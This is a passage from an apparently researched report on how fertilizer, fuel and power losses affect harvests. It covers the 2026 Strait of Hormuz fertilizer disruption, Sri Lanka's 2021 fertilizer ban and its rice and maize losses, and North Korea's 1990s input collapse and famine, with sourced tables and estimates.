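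Although the world harvest was stable, the same article reports that expensive fertilizer worsened hunger in poor countries that relied on imports. Their losses were too small to show in a world total dominated by China, India, the United States and Europe.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The second shock began after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz (Villalobos and Pollard, *UN official urges Iran, US to let fertilisers through Hormuz Strait*). A US blockade of Iranian ports added to the disruption. IFDC (2026), an organisation that promotes fertilizer use in poor countries, cited FAO in reporting delays to 1.5–3 million tonnes of fertilizer trade a month.

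Factories that could not ship their fertilizer soon had to stop making it because storage filled up and few empty ships arrived. Qatar halted LNG production in March and then stopped making urea and ammonia, while large producers in Saudi Arabia temporarily suspended urea production, according to ABNA's *La crise mondiale des engrais s'aggrave avec les perturbations du trafic*. The loss of LNG spread the shortage to South Asia. Four of Bangladesh's five urea plants closed in March and were still shut in October, EnterpriseAM reports.

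By the spring, the Middle East, India, Bangladesh and Russia had together lost at least 2 million tonnes of urea production, according to an Argus estimate in AsiaOne. That is about 1% of the world's annual output. Nearly a million more tonnes were on ships that could not leave the Gulf.

After a provisional peace agreement in June, fertilizer shipments had begun to pick up by the end of the month, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Fertilizer Exports Ramp Up Through Strait of Hormuz* (2026). But the ceasefire collapsed in mid-July, and exports stayed far below their pre-war level, as Yeni Şafak's *Fertilizer supply crisis deepens amid Hormuz blockade* reports.

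Rahman (2026) reported in *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* that exports had recovered little by autumn. The Middle East exported 994,000 tonnes of fertilizer in September, down from 3.41 million a year earlier, according to shipping data reproduced in UA.News' *Middle East fertilizer exports fall 70–75%*. Only eight ships carrying urea left the Gulf that month.

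Some producers found ways around the blockade. Saudi Arabia moved fertilizer overland to the Red Sea, though too little to make up for the lost sea route. The main producer in the United Arab Emirates told The National that it had exported 95% of its UAE output in the third quarter, up from 56% in the second, but did not explain how. In mid-November the strait was still largely closed, and a UN official was asking Iran and the United States to let five fertilizer ships through each day.

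World fertilizer trade fell much less than Gulf exports. BIMCO found that total fertilizer shipments were 11% lower between the start of the war and mid-June than a year earlier, and urea shipments were 12% lower. ABNA, citing the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), reports that world exports of nitrogen fertilizer fell by about 9% in the first half of the year. Saudi exports fell by 63% and Qatar's by 37%, but China, the United States and other countries sold more.

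FAO's trade figures suggest a larger fall, from 132 million tonnes of fertilizer in January–August 2025 to 113 million in the same months of 2026, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. The 2026 figure is probably too low. In November 2025, Antip gave only 115 million tonnes for the first nine months of 2025, less than FAO now gives for the first eight. If countries report late again, the 2026 total will also rise and the 14% fall will shrink.

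### Prices and government responses

Urea cost $400–475 a tonne before the war. It peaked in April at $720–918, depending on the market and on whether the figure is a daily price or a monthly average. By June it had fallen back to about $450–475. Fakti.bg's *Nitrogen fertilizer prices fell by 50%* notes that the fall began before the June agreement, as northern farmers finished their main applications and traders expected China to resume exports. FAO's experts attributed the fall to weaker demand, and the brokerage StoneX estimated that world nitrogen consumption had fallen by 5%.

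Prices stayed low in the autumn even though the Gulf was still almost closed. China announced two more rounds of urea exports in late September and early October, of perhaps 1.5–2 million tonnes each, according to IFDC's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #34* (2026). In its October tender, India received offers as low as $352 a tonne including freight. Most other sellers refused to match that price, and India bought only 410,000 of the 1.7 million tonnes it wanted.

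Ammonia became more expensive in the same months. European gas passed €100 per megawatt-hour on 28 October, and about a third of the region's ammonia production shut down, according to CRU's *Fertilizer International 532 May-Jun 2026* (2026). The head of Fertiglobe, the UAE's main producer, told The National in November that European plants would spend about $1,000 to make a tonne of ammonia that sold for $750. His company benefits from high prices, but the figure is consistent with the cost of gas. Egypt also cut gas deliveries to its fertilizer producers, first by 20% and then, in November, by another 33%. Eight months after it began in the Gulf, the shortage was therefore reducing production in Europe and Egypt.

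Phosphate remained scarce because its producers could not get enough sulphur. IFDC's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #27* (2026) reports that sulphur reached about 65% of the cash cost of making some phosphate fertilizers, up from the normal 10–20%. IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (2026) found in September that nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels while phosphate was still scarce and expensive. Many farmers can draw on phosphate in the soil for a few seasons, so this part of the shock may take longer to affect harvests.

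Governments responded much as they had in 2021 and 2022. China, Russia, Türkiye and Egypt limited exports, according to the Oman Observer (2026), and the World Trade Organization estimated that trade restrictions could affect up to 15% of the world's fertilizer exports. Some governments later relaxed their limits. Russia, for example, raised its six-month export quota from about 18.7 to 20 million tonnes in April. India subsidized its farmers and, in the spring, bought a record amount of urea at nearly twice the price of two months before. Ghana gave farmers free fertilizer. Saudi Arabia sent phosphate to Ethiopia by other routes, and the United States suspended some duties on Moroccan phosphate.

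### Warnings in spring and harvests since

FAO warned on 20 May of a possible "severe" global food price crisis within six to twelve months, as reported in S&P Global's *Strait of Hormuz closure may trigger 'severe' food price crisis* (2026). Its Director-General, Qu Dongyu, expected lower yields and tighter food supplies in late 2026 and in 2027, according to Farming News' *Fertilizer scarcity will affect next harvests and food supplies, FAO warns*. In Western Australia, an industry group expected farmers to sow 14% less wheat.

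Economists disagreed about the danger. According to a later post on the Food Security Portal, Arita and Joseph Glauber of IFPRI argued early on that the disruption would probably have only a limited effect on grain markets and food prices. Low grain prices had left farmers with less money than in 2022, but those prices were the result of large recent harvests.

The 2026 harvest has so far supported the more cautious view. In late May, FAO forecast a world cereal harvest of 2,982 million tonnes, 2% less than in 2025, according to MercoPress' *FAO expects world cereal output and trade projected to decline* (2026). By 4 December, FAO had raised its forecast to 3,000 million tonnes, which would be 1.7% below the 2025 record but still the second-largest harvest ever. The table gives FAO's November forecasts by crop, as El Balad reports them.

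| Crop | 2026 forecast (million tonnes) | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 819 | −2.8% |
| Maize and other coarse grains | 1,628 | −0.8% |
| Rice | 552 | −2.5% |
| All cereals | 2,999 | −1.7% |

The shock reduced this harvest by at most about 1.7%, if the harvest would otherwise have matched the previous year's record. Some decline was likely after a record year, and low grain prices had already made wheat less attractive to plant. WAM's *Global cereal stocks forecast to rise by 17.2 million tonnes in 2027* (2026) reports that FAO attributes the decline in rice to poor profits and bad weather from El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall. Expensive fertilizer reduces farmers' profits, so it may account for part of the decline in rice, but FAO gives no separate figure for it.

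In November, FAO's price index of traded foods was only 5.4% higher than a year earlier. FAO expects world grain stocks to grow. Cereal production in low-income countries that import much of their food is likely to rise by about 2% in 2026, according to WAM's *Aggregate cereal production among LIFDCs forecast at 126.5 million tonnes in 2026* (2026). The number of countries that need outside help with food is unchanged at 41, and conflict is still the main cause.

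The war started late enough in the season to spare many crops. In much of the Northern Hemisphere, farmers already had their spring fertilizer when the strait closed. Egypt's wheat, which farmers harvest in spring, was largely unaffected. The price of a 50-kilogram sack of urea then rose from about 270 Egyptian pounds before the war to more than 1,500, and Egyptian farmers began to favour summer crops that need little nitrogen.

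Any larger losses will therefore show up in 2027. FAO (2026) found that fertilizer was least affordable relative to crop prices between April and June, and it expects world production of nitrogen fertilizer to fall for 2026 as a whole. South Africa's maize plantings could shrink by about 10%. S&P Global has cut its forecasts for Brazil's maize and soybean crops by 6 million tonnes each, or about 4% and 3% respectively. El Niño and scarce diesel also contribute to these forecasts, so a poor harvest in 2027 would be hard to blame on fertilizer alone.

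The most serious warnings apply only if the disruption lasts. In November, Jorge Moreira da Silva, who leads the UN's work on fertilizer shipments, said that 45 million people could face acute hunger if farmers kept missing planting seasons. He had heard that farmers in Nepal could no longer afford fertilizer.

### Partial and complete losses

In both shocks, high prices determined where production and use fell. European plants with expensive gas shut down while plants with cheap gas or coal kept running. Farmers skipped phosphate and potash before nitrogen, and those who had been applying more nitrogen than their crops could use could apply less without reducing their yields. Manufacturers of plastics and explosives, who use about a quarter of the world's ammonia, could also cut back. Because most of the lost nitrogen would have added little to the harvest, a shortage of around 5% reduced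 the world's grain harvest by much less than 5%.

When fertilizer prices rise, supplies go to the uses that earn the most money, which are not always the ones that produce the most food. A poor farmer in Nepal may gain more grain from a sack of urea than a Dutch farmer does, yet stop buying it first.

After an input halt, a high price could not bring more fertilizer to market because no factory would be making any. China could not release extra urea to replace what the Gulf had stopped selling. Farmers and governments could ration what was in warehouses until it ran out. In 2022 and 2026, farmers also kept most of their diesel, electricity, seed and pesticides, which an input halt would take away or leave stranded.

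The small losses from these shocks also can't be scaled up to estimate the effect of losing all the fertilizer, because yield falls faster as the cut deepens. On the long-term curve, a field that receives 190 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare loses about 0.67% of its yield after a 5% cut and 76% after losing all of its fertilizer. Multiplying the smaller loss by twenty would give only about 13%.

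The two shocks are better evidence about how long a disruption can last. In 2022 most of the closed plants were intact and restarted once gas became cheaper. In 2026 much of the Gulf's capacity survived, its customers wanted to buy, and the governments involved were negotiating, but after seven months of war, September exports were still 71% below normal. In mid-July, about 850,000 tonnes of finished urea was stranded in the Gulf and Iran, enough to fertilize more than 4 million hectares at the world's average rate.

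## Sri Lanka's fertilizer ban of 2021

Most farmers still got most of their usual nitrogen in the shocks of 2021–2022 and 2026. But farmers in Sri Lanka, a country of 22 million people, grew their main rice crop of 2021–22 with hardly any, because the government had banned imports of synthetic fertilizer and pesticides. They harvested 37% less than the year before. The ban is a rare national test of how harvests respond in the first season after such a loss, though mainly for flooded rice, which depends less on fertilizer than wheat and maize do.

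Sri Lankan farmers grow rice in two seasons. The main season, Maha, runs from September to March, and the smaller Yala season from April to September. Official statistics give the weight of paddy, the unmilled grain, of which about 68% becomes rice.

### Terms of the ban

President Gotabaya Rajapaksa told parliament in January 2020 that he wanted all farms to use only organic fertilizer within a decade. According to *The politics of glyphosate regulation*, his cabinet banned imports of all chemical fertilizers and pesticides on 27 April 2021, and the ban took effect on 6 May.

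The rules cancelled existing import licences but let in shipments already at sea by 5 May, and importers could still apply for special licences for some products, according to Ada Derana's *Importation of chemicals for non-agricultural sectors allowed on approval* (2021). At the end of July the government also allowed licences for micronutrients, according to the Department of Imports and Exports Control's *Special notice on submission of licenses for importation of chelated minerals*. Crops need only traces of micronutrients, so these could not replace urea.

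Existing stocks supplied farmers through the first season. Rice farmers received 83,814 tonnes of urea for Yala 2021, or about 73 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, according to *AgStat*, the agriculture department's statistical yearbook (Pushpakumari and Hettiarachchi, 2022). Urea imports fell from 495,000 tonnes in 2020 to 170,000 in 2021. Farmers of all crops received 216,000 tonnes in 2021, so the country must have run down its stocks by at least 46,000 tonnes. The government distributed no chemical fertilizer for Maha 2021/22.

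The government handed out organic products instead. The yearbook lists about 23,800 tonnes of compost and 14.9 million units of liquid fertilizer, labelled as tonnes but which must be litres. If the compost was 1.5% nitrogen and the liquids 5%, they contained about 1,100 tonnes of nitrogen, or 3% of what the urea had supplied for Yala. Farmers also made their own compost, but few had enough. *FAO/WFP Crop and Food Security Assessment Mission* (2022), a field assessment by two UN food agencies, found that farmers' training covered how to mix compost but not how to apply it.

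After months of protests by farmers, the agriculture minister announced on 24 November that private companies could import fertilizer and pesticides again, according to Central Chronicle's *Sri Lanka partially lifts ban on chemical fertilisers*. Global Trade Alert's *Sri Lanka* dates the formal end of the ban to 29 November. By then farmers had sown most of the Maha rice, and world urea prices were near their peak. A 50-kilogram bag that had cost farmers 1,500 rupees with a subsidy now sold for 40,000–50,000 rupees.

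### Rice harvests

The table gives the official results. The figures for the two later seasons come from the Central Province Ministry of Agriculture's *Statistics* (2023), which reprints the census department's national totals.

| Season | Area harvested (ha) | Paddy production (million tonnes) | Production per hectare harvested (t) | Change in production from the same season a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
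| Maha 2020/21 | 762,000 | 3.06 | 4.02 | −4% |
| Yala 2021 | 497,000 | 2.09 | 4.20 | +9% |
| Maha 2021/22 | 766,000 | 1.93 | 2.52 | −37% |
| Yala 2022 | 480,000 | 1.46 | 3.04 | −30% |

These are measurements rather than forecasts. Each season, officials record the area of every paddy holding and also harvest sample plots in 4,000 tracts across the country, according to the Department of Census and Statistics' *Agriculture*.

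The 2021 Yala rice harvest was good because farmers still had fertilizer, and production fell in the following season. The often-repeated claim that rice production fell by 20% in the first six months of the ban is therefore wrong.

Sri Lanka had nitrogen fertilizer again in the Yala season of 2022. It bought 65,500 tonnes of urea on credit from India, and the planted area then roughly doubled from 248,000 hectares, according to the Daily Mirror (2023). That urea supplied an average of about 63 kilograms of nitrogen per harvested hectare, not far below the year before. But much of it seems to have arrived late. In June and July, FAO and WFP saw stunted, yellowing rice across the country, and several farmers told them they had applied only 10–20% of the nitrogen their crops needed.

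Rice harvests partly recovered in 2023, when fertilizer was widely available. EconomyNext's *Sri Lanka minor (yala) season paddy crop up 25-pct in 2023* (2023) gives 2.63 million tonnes of paddy for the Maha season and 1.83 million for the Yala season. The total was still about 13% below the 2021 harvest.

### Maize and tea

Maize production fell more sharply than rice production, dropping 61% from 475,000 tonnes in 2020/21 to 187,000 in 2021/22. Yields fell by 42%, from 4.4 to 2.6 tonnes per hectare. Most maize farmers grow imported hybrids that need a lot of fertilizer. They also planted about a third less land because they expected weeds and insects to damage a crop they could not spray.

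Professor Marambe, a critic of the ban, told the Daily Mirror that about 85% of the maize goes into animal feed. The country could not afford to import enough to fill the gap, and up to 80% of poultry and egg farms closed in several districts. Chicken and eggs are the main protein foods in Sri Lanka, so the loss of a feed crop quickly affected people's diets.

Tea output did not fall until 2022, when it dropped to about 250 million kilograms from roughly 300 million in 2021. Growers received 59,000 tonnes of urea in 2021, and the official index of tea output rose by about 8% that year. Fuel shortages and power cuts also disrupted the tea industry in 2022, so the ban cannot explain the whole drop.

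### Why the quoted losses differ

Estimates of the rice loss range from about a third to a half. The Daily Mirror's *National average rice yield hits nearly 50-year-low in Maha season* gives the lowest commonly cited figure, a 34% fall in the official average yield between the two Maha seasons. FAO and WFP estimated that production fell by 39% in the Maha season and by 42% for the two harvests of 2022 combined.

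The 42% loss includes a forecast for the Yala harvest. The assessment team visited before that harvest and expected 1.12 million tonnes, but farmers harvested 1.46 million. With the measured Yala crop, the loss for the year was 34%. WFP's *Food crisis in Sri Lanka likely to worsen amid poor agricultural production*, a press release about the same assessment, rounded the 42% up to "nearly 50 percent". S&P Global also reported a 50% loss for Maha, but that was a pre-harvest forecast that wrongly assumed farmers would plant less land.

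Yield figures differ for the same harvest. The average for 2021 was 4.09 tonnes per hectare on the gross harvested area, or 4.57 on the net area, which leaves out the earth banks between fields. The Central Bank uses the net figure, according to *Suitability of paddy cultivation in the Western province of Sri Lanka*. The agriculture department's yearbook gives 4.31, an average of the district yields. Mixing these measures distorts estimates of the loss. FAO and WFP put the Maha yield 45% below its three-year average, but they appear to have compared a gross figure with a net one. Dividing their production totals by their areas gives a 41% drop.

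### The ban and the economic crisis

Sri Lanka was also running out of foreign currency, and it defaulted on its debts in 2022. The ban covered the whole country at once, so there are no rice farms with a normal fertilizer supply for comparison. The official figures only compare one year with another, so they include the effects of everything else that changed.

Most of the other explanations for the smaller Maha harvest are weak. Farmers harvested slightly more land than the year before, so the whole loss came from lower yields. The harvested area grew partly because the government had promised farmers organic fertilizer and compensation for lost yield. FAO and WFP found that farmers had enough seed, fuel and machinery to sow and harvest the crop.

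Floods in October and November and dry spells from December to February damaged some fields. FAO and WFP do not list Uva, in the south-east, among the affected provinces, but by their figures rice yields there fell by 38%, the same as nationally. Bad weather therefore probably added little to the national loss, although it may have increased losses in the worst districts, such as Batticaloa on the flood-hit east coast, where yields fell by 59%.

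Weeds are harder to rule out as a cause of the loss. Herbicide imports fell by 55% in 2021, and FAO and WFP saw heavy weed growth in many rice fields. The weed growth was also an effect of the ban, but it means the Maha loss overstates the effect of losing nitrogen alone.

The ban was the main cause of the Maha loss, although a shortage of dollars might have reduced fertilizer use even without it. Importing as much urea as in 2020 would have cost about $450 million at the late-2021 price of $900 a tonne, nearly a quarter of the foreign reserves that remained in May 2022. But importers would have bought much of the Maha supply in mid-2021, when urea was cheaper and reserves were larger.

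The crisis contributed more to the poor Yala harvest of 2022. Fertilizer imports were legal again by then, but the country could hardly pay for them. Severe fuel shortages began in March, and some farmers could not pump water when their crops needed it. Rain was also below average in two provinces that grow about a quarter of the Yala rice.

### Comparison with field trials

The loss in the Maha season is about what agronomists would expect. In trials on Asian farms, rice that gets no nitrogen fertilizer for one season commonly yields roughly a quarter to two-fifths less than fully fertilized rice.

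Ladha and colleagues found that rice takes up 36% of the nitrogen applied to it, and the crop needs to take up 17 kilograms per tonne of grain. By a rough calculation, losing the 73 kilograms per hectare applied in Yala 2021 would therefore reduce the yield by 73 × 0.36 ÷ 17 = 1.5 tonnes per hectare. The measured Maha yield also fell by 1.5 tonnes, from 4.02 to 2.52.

The close match is partly luck. Farmers usually need more nitrogen in Maha, and at the officially recommended rate of about 105 kilograms, the calculation gives a loss of 2.2 tonnes. But the calculation overstates the loss by assuming that the last kilograms of nitrogen add as much grain as the first. Some farmers bought fertilizer on the black market, which would have reduced the actual loss. Weeds increased it. If weeds took a tenth of the crop, the lack of fertilizer reduced yields by about 30%.

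The government had evidence that substitutes would not prevent such a loss. Its agriculture department had tested a local biofertilizer (a product containing live microbes) on rice in 2017 and 2018. According to *A critical examination of crop-yield data for vegetables, maize and Tea* (2023), the department's principal soil scientist advised against using it to replace even 35% of the recommended chemical fertilizer, because yields fell significantly.

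Other countries could suffer larger losses than Sri Lanka did. Sri Lankan rice farmers used about as much nitrogen as the world average, and much less than farmers in China or western Europe.

### How Sri Lankans stayed fed

Sri Lanka had a severe food crisis in 2022 but no famine. By July, rice cost more than twice as much as a year earlier. FAO and WFP estimated from a survey of 2,970 households that 6.2 million people were moderately short of food and 66,000 severely short. About a quarter of households were skipping meals.

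Sri Lanka's two harvests in 2022 produced about 1.2 million tonnes less milled rice than those of 2021. In the first six months of 2022, the country imported 472,000 tonnes of rice, including 45,000 tonnes of food aid, and FAO and WFP expected it to draw another 250,000 tonnes from stocks that year. The imports and the expected draw equalled about 60% of the loss. Sri Lanka also imported 425,000 tonnes of wheat, which it does not grow, in those six months. India's support packages, worth $2.4 billion, helped pay for essential imports.

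In a worldwide halt, other countries would lose their own harvests and have little grain to sell, lend or give away. Without imports, Sri Lanka's 2022 rice crop and the 250,000 tonnes from stocks would have supplied about 115 kilograms per person for the year, or about 1,100 kilocalories a day, before subtracting seed and waste. In 2021, Sri Lankans had 190 kilograms of cereals each and more than 3,000 kilocalories a day from all foods.

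The next crop would also have been smaller. Farmers would have had no Indian urea for Yala, and a halt would have taken away the diesel they used to plough and harvest during Maha. They would still have had seed, since about 90% of them sowed grain saved from earlier harvests. They would also have kept much of their irrigation water, which reaches the fields through canals.

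## North Korea's loss of fuel, fertilizer and electricity in the 1990s

In the 1990s North Korea lost most of its fertilizer and farm diesel and about half of its electricity, and the shortages lasted for years. Sri Lanka, by comparison, lost its fertilizer for one main season but kept most of its fuel and power. North Korea's grain harvest fell by a third or more, and hundreds of thousands of people died in a famine that began around 1994. Researchers disagree about how much of the famine was due to the lost inputs, because the government also decided who received the remaining food.

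### Farming before 1990

The North Korean government wanted the country to feed itself, although the growing season is short and only about a fifth of the land is arable. From the 1960s it tried to make up for these limits with machines, electric pumps and chemicals. *Famine in North Korea* (Haggard and Noland, 2007) describes the result as one of the world's most input-intensive farm systems. The farms had to feed a mostly urban population, and 60–70% of people depended on state grain rations.

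*Fuel and Famine* (Williams, Von Hippel and Hayes, 2000) used UN surveys and research by the Nautilus Institute in California to estimate the machinery, irrigation and fertilizer used on North Korean farms. Farmers had about 70,000 diesel tractors, or seven for every 100 hectares of prime rice and maize land. More than 30,000 pumping stations, most of them electric, watered about a million hectares. Domestic factories made 80–90% of the fertilizer, producing 600,000–800,000 tonnes of nutrients (nitrogen, phosphate and potash) a year.

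The fertilizer factories used coal as both fuel and raw material. Making 700,000 tonnes of nutrients, roughly a year's requirement, took 1.5–2 million tonnes of coal and 5 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, more than a tenth of what the country generated in 1990. North Korea mined its own coal but had no oil. In 1990 it imported 2.5 million tonnes of crude from China, Russia and Iran, and another 0.6 million tonnes of refined fuel from China. The Soviet Union supplied heavily subsidized oil, as well as spare parts for power stations and factories.

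### From the end of Soviet subsidies to famine

The Soviet Union began to cut its aid in 1987, and in 1990 it demanded world prices in foreign currency, which North Korea could hardly pay. According to Haggard and Noland, imports from Russia fell in 1991 by an amount equal to 40% of all North Korea's imports. By 1993, imports from Russia were a tenth of their 1987–1990 average. China made up part of the loss, and in 1993 it supplied 77% of North Korea's imported fuel and 68% of its imported food. Then China demanded cash too, and its grain shipments fell from 740,000 tonnes in 1993 to 153,000 in 1995.

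People were short of food well before the 1995 floods. The government cut rations by 10% after 1987, urged people in 1991 to eat only two meals a day, and cut rations by another 10% in 1992. A South Korean Buddhist charity later interviewed about 1,000 refugees, and nearly two-thirds of those who gave a date said regular rations had stopped by the end of 1994. Just over half of them came from two badly affected provinces in the north-east, so rations probably lasted longer in the country as a whole.

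The table compares supplies before the crisis with those of the mid to late 1990s, using estimates by Williams and colleagues.

| Input | Around 1990 | Mid to late 1990s | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil imports | 3.1 million tonnes | No comparable total | about 40% |
| Diesel used on farms | 120,000 tonnes | 25,000–35,000 tonnes | 21–29% |
| Electricity generated | 46 billion kWh | 24 billion kWh | 52% |
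| Fertilizer made in the country (nutrients) | 600,000–800,000 tonnes | less than 100,000 tonnes | less than 17% |
| Usable power of tractors and small farm engines | 2,200 megawatts | about 440 megawatts | 20% |

The timing of the fertilizer loss is uncertain. Government figures show a steep drop from 1994, while UN World Food Programme (WFP) figures show a steady decline throughout the decade.

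Estimates of the harvest differ even more. The next table gives three of the series that Haggard and Noland compare, together with grain imports, including food aid. All figures are in millions of tonnes.

| Year | Harvest, official figures | Harvest, US Department of Agriculture | Harvest, South Korean government | Grain imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 9.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 | no figure |
| 1991 | 8.9 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
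| 1992 | 8.8 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| 1993 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 1994 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| 1995 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 1996 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

North Korea's official harvest figure fell by 72% between 1990 and 1996, while the American estimate fell by 33% and the South Korean estimate by 37%. Haggard and Noland distrust the official series because a country harvesting 9 million tonnes would have had no reason to cut rations. They suggest that the government hid its weakness during the nuclear dispute of the early 1990s and later had a motive to exaggerate its losses to attract aid. It may also have switched from counting unhulled grain to counting hulled grain. Williams and colleagues report a fall from 8 to 2.5 million tonnes, which is probably too large for the same reasons.

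By the American estimates, almost the whole decline had happened by 1994, the year before the floods.

### How one shortage caused another

Steelworks and parts factories slowed for lack of coal, and by 1996 the country made 36% as much steel as in 1990. Without steel and spare parts, railway workers could not repair tracks and locomotives, so trains delivered less coal to the factories and power stations. Many trains were electric and stopped whenever the power failed. Mines also lacked parts and power, and coal production halved.

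Fertilizer factories suffered from all of these failures. They needed coal, electricity, and trains to bring the coal and carry 1.5–2.5 million tonnes of finished fertilizer to the farms. The important nitrogen plant at Hamhung had stopped working by 1994. Williams and colleagues argue that energy shortages would have limited fertilizer production even at rebuilt plants.

Farms ran short of diesel partly because the army had priority. The national supply fell from 750,000 tonnes in 1990 to about 300,000, but the army's allocation fell only from 200,000 to 160,000 tonnes. That left about 140,000 tonnes for everyone else, which is what farms alone needed. Farms received a smaller share of the national supply than before the crisis, even though people were starving. Calculations of how long stored diesel could keep the world's farms running assume that governments would give farms priority.

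Truck freight fell by an estimated 75%, so farmers relied more on tractors to haul goods, which left less fuel and tractor time for ploughing and harvesting. A photograph in National Geographic's *North Korea* shows a tractor with a coal gasifier fitted to the back. By 1998 farmers grew all their maize with hand labour and draft animals, and used machines on rice only for the first tillage. Fieldwork took about 65% more human labour than it would have with normal supplies, while the workers were short of food.

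Irrigation declined less, but it failed at critical times. Pumps received about three quarters of the electricity they needed over a year. More than half of the pumping took place in May, when it required over a third of the country's working generating capacity. Records from three large pumping stations showed an average of nearly 600 power failures and 2,300 hours without power a year. Crops received about a quarter less water than they needed.

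In the late 1990s North Korean rice yielded 3.1 tonnes per hectare and maize 2.6, about half of the 6.0 and 5.0 tonnes that Williams and colleagues consider normal. Farms then had 22% of their normal fertilizer, 30% of their fuel and 75% of their irrigation water. The researchers blame the lack of fertilizer more than any other shortage. Their estimates of normal yields are partly based on 1990 data, so they could be too high and exaggerate the loss.

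### Floods, farm policy and late aid

The government blamed the famine on the weather. It reported that floods in July and August 1995 had destroyed nearly 2 million tonnes of grain and displaced 5.4 million people. More floods followed in 1996, and FAO/WFP (1997) reported a drought and a destructive typhoon in the summer of 1997. In December 1996 the two UN agencies put flood losses at only about 300,000 tonnes of grain. They also found that half of the 2.3-million-tonne maize crop was missing, and thought hungry people had eaten it in August and September, before the main harvest.

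Two economic studies that Haggard and Noland cite also give the floods a minor role. Heather Smith and Yiping Huang analysed farm production statistically and concluded that the loss of inputs after the end of socialist trade set off the crisis, and that weather was at most a secondary cause. A simulation by Noland and two colleagues found that restoring the flooded land and equipment would have added little food.

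The UN crop missions also found that lack of inputs and economic decline had already reduced production before the floods (FAO/WFP, 1998). In a later report, FAO/WFP recalled warning that input shortages would limit the harvest even in good weather. Weather still affected harvests from year to year. The 1997 maize crop was the smallest on record (FAO/WFP, 1997), while FAO's *UN Food Agencies Say North Korea Still Needs Substantial Food Assistance* forecast a 1998 grain harvest about 30% larger than the year before. The floods also caused some of the loss of inputs by damaging coal mines, power lines and hydroelectric dams.

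Government policy made farms more vulnerable. Farmers had cleared hillsides to plant more grain, which increased erosion and worsened the flooding. Years of continuous cropping and heavy fertilizer use had exhausted and acidified the soil. The government made small concessions, such as larger private gardens, but refused to change the collective farms. At a UN meeting on farm recovery in 1998, its delegates walked out when a foreign participant used the word "reform".

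Vietnam suffered a similar loss of Soviet trade and nearly tripled its exports between 1990 and 1995 after reforming its economy. North Korea's exports fell by 50–60% in the same years. If its exports had grown as Vietnam's did, North Korea could have bought much more grain, fuel and fertilizer.

Foreign aid came late, partly because the government concealed how bad things were. It invited WFP in 1991 but showed the visiting team no evidence of a special need. Donors were also slow. In 1994 North Korean negotiators asked the United States for 2.5 million tonnes of food, and the Americans seem not to have understood what the request implied. After the government's public appeal in August 1995, donors first promised only 20,250 tonnes of rice. Most of the shortfall remained the following May, according to FAO/WFP's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1996).

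### Was there enough food?

Haggard and Noland argue that the famine was mainly a failure of entitlement, the economist Amartya Sen's term for people's ability to obtain food through work, trade or the state. They calculate that harvests, imports and aid together exceeded the population's minimum needs in every year of the 1990s, so no one would have starved if the government had distributed this food equally.

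North Korea had little grain to spare. By the American harvest estimates, the 1994 crop and that year's imports came to 3.9 million tonnes, or about 178 kilograms for each of 22 million people. FAO and WFP set the minimum at 167 kilograms of cereals a year, or about 1,600 kilocalories a day. If seed, spoilage and animal feed took a tenth of the harvest, only about 162 kilograms would have remained. Smith argued that the minimum should be about 20% lower, at about 134 kilograms, because North Koreans also ate potatoes and beans. By that standard there was enough grain, but only if people shared it almost equally.

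In November 1997, people on rations in the capital, Pyongyang, received 9.9 kilograms of grain each, compared with 5.6 in Kangwon province. The industrial cities of the north-east suffered badly because their residents had no crops of their own and their factories had closed. *The Politics of Famine in North Korea* (Natsios, 1999) says the government appears to have cut off rations to the north-east from 1994 as a form of triage. Haggard and Noland consider much of the evidence for a deliberate choice circumstantial, because the transport system had also broken down. But until 1997 the government insisted that food aid arrive through a west-coast port, although trains could hardly carry it across the country.

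Farmers who no longer trusted the ration system then withheld grain from it. After the 1995 harvest, the state cut their yearly grain allowance from 167 to 107 kilograms, and many responded by hiding grain, harvesting early or selling on the black market. In May 1997, FAO/WFP found the system on the verge of collapse.

As food aid increased, the government bought less food abroad. In 1999 it imported less than 200,000 tonnes of grain commercially and bought 40 fighter jets from Kazakhstan.

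Other researchers, including Suk Lee and Meredith Woo-Cumings, argue that there was too little food and that the state shared it fairly evenly. The differences between provinces are evidence against even sharing. But a bad distribution system would probably have killed far fewer people if the harvest had stayed at its 1990 level. The loss of inputs explains most of the fall in production, and the government's decisions about rations and imports explain why so many people died from it. The two causes overlap, because trucks and trains need fuel and power to carry grain to cities.

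Haggard and Noland argue that the government should have imported more food, and they calculate that fairly small purchases would have closed the gap between supply and need. Like Sri Lanka's imports in 2022, this remedy depends on normal harvests elsewhere.

### How many people died

Estimates of excess deaths in North Korea, meaning deaths above the number expected without a famine, range from about 220,000 to 3.5 million because researchers used very different evidence. A Buddhist charity later called Good Friends and a team from Johns Hopkins University interviewed refugees in China. Lee worked from official statistics. *The North Korean Famine and Its Demographic Impact* (Goodkind and West, 2001) also drew on data from China's famine of 1958–1962. *Demographic Changes in North Korea (1993-2008)* (Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek, 2012) used the censuses of 1993 and 2008.

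| Source | Method | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean officials | Public statements covering 1995–1998 | 220,000 |
| Good Friends | Applied the death rate in refugees' families to the whole country | 2.8–3.5 million |
| Johns Hopkins team | Estimated a 12% loss of population in one north-eastern province; the total applies that rate nationwide | 2.6 million |
| Goodkind and West | Applied death rates from China's famine; the lower figure adjusts for malnutrition measured in 1998 | 605,000–1 million |
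| Lee | Modelled death rates by age and sex for 1994–1999 | 668,000 |
| Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek | Reconstructed the population between the censuses and compared it with a projection without famine | 240,000–420,000 |

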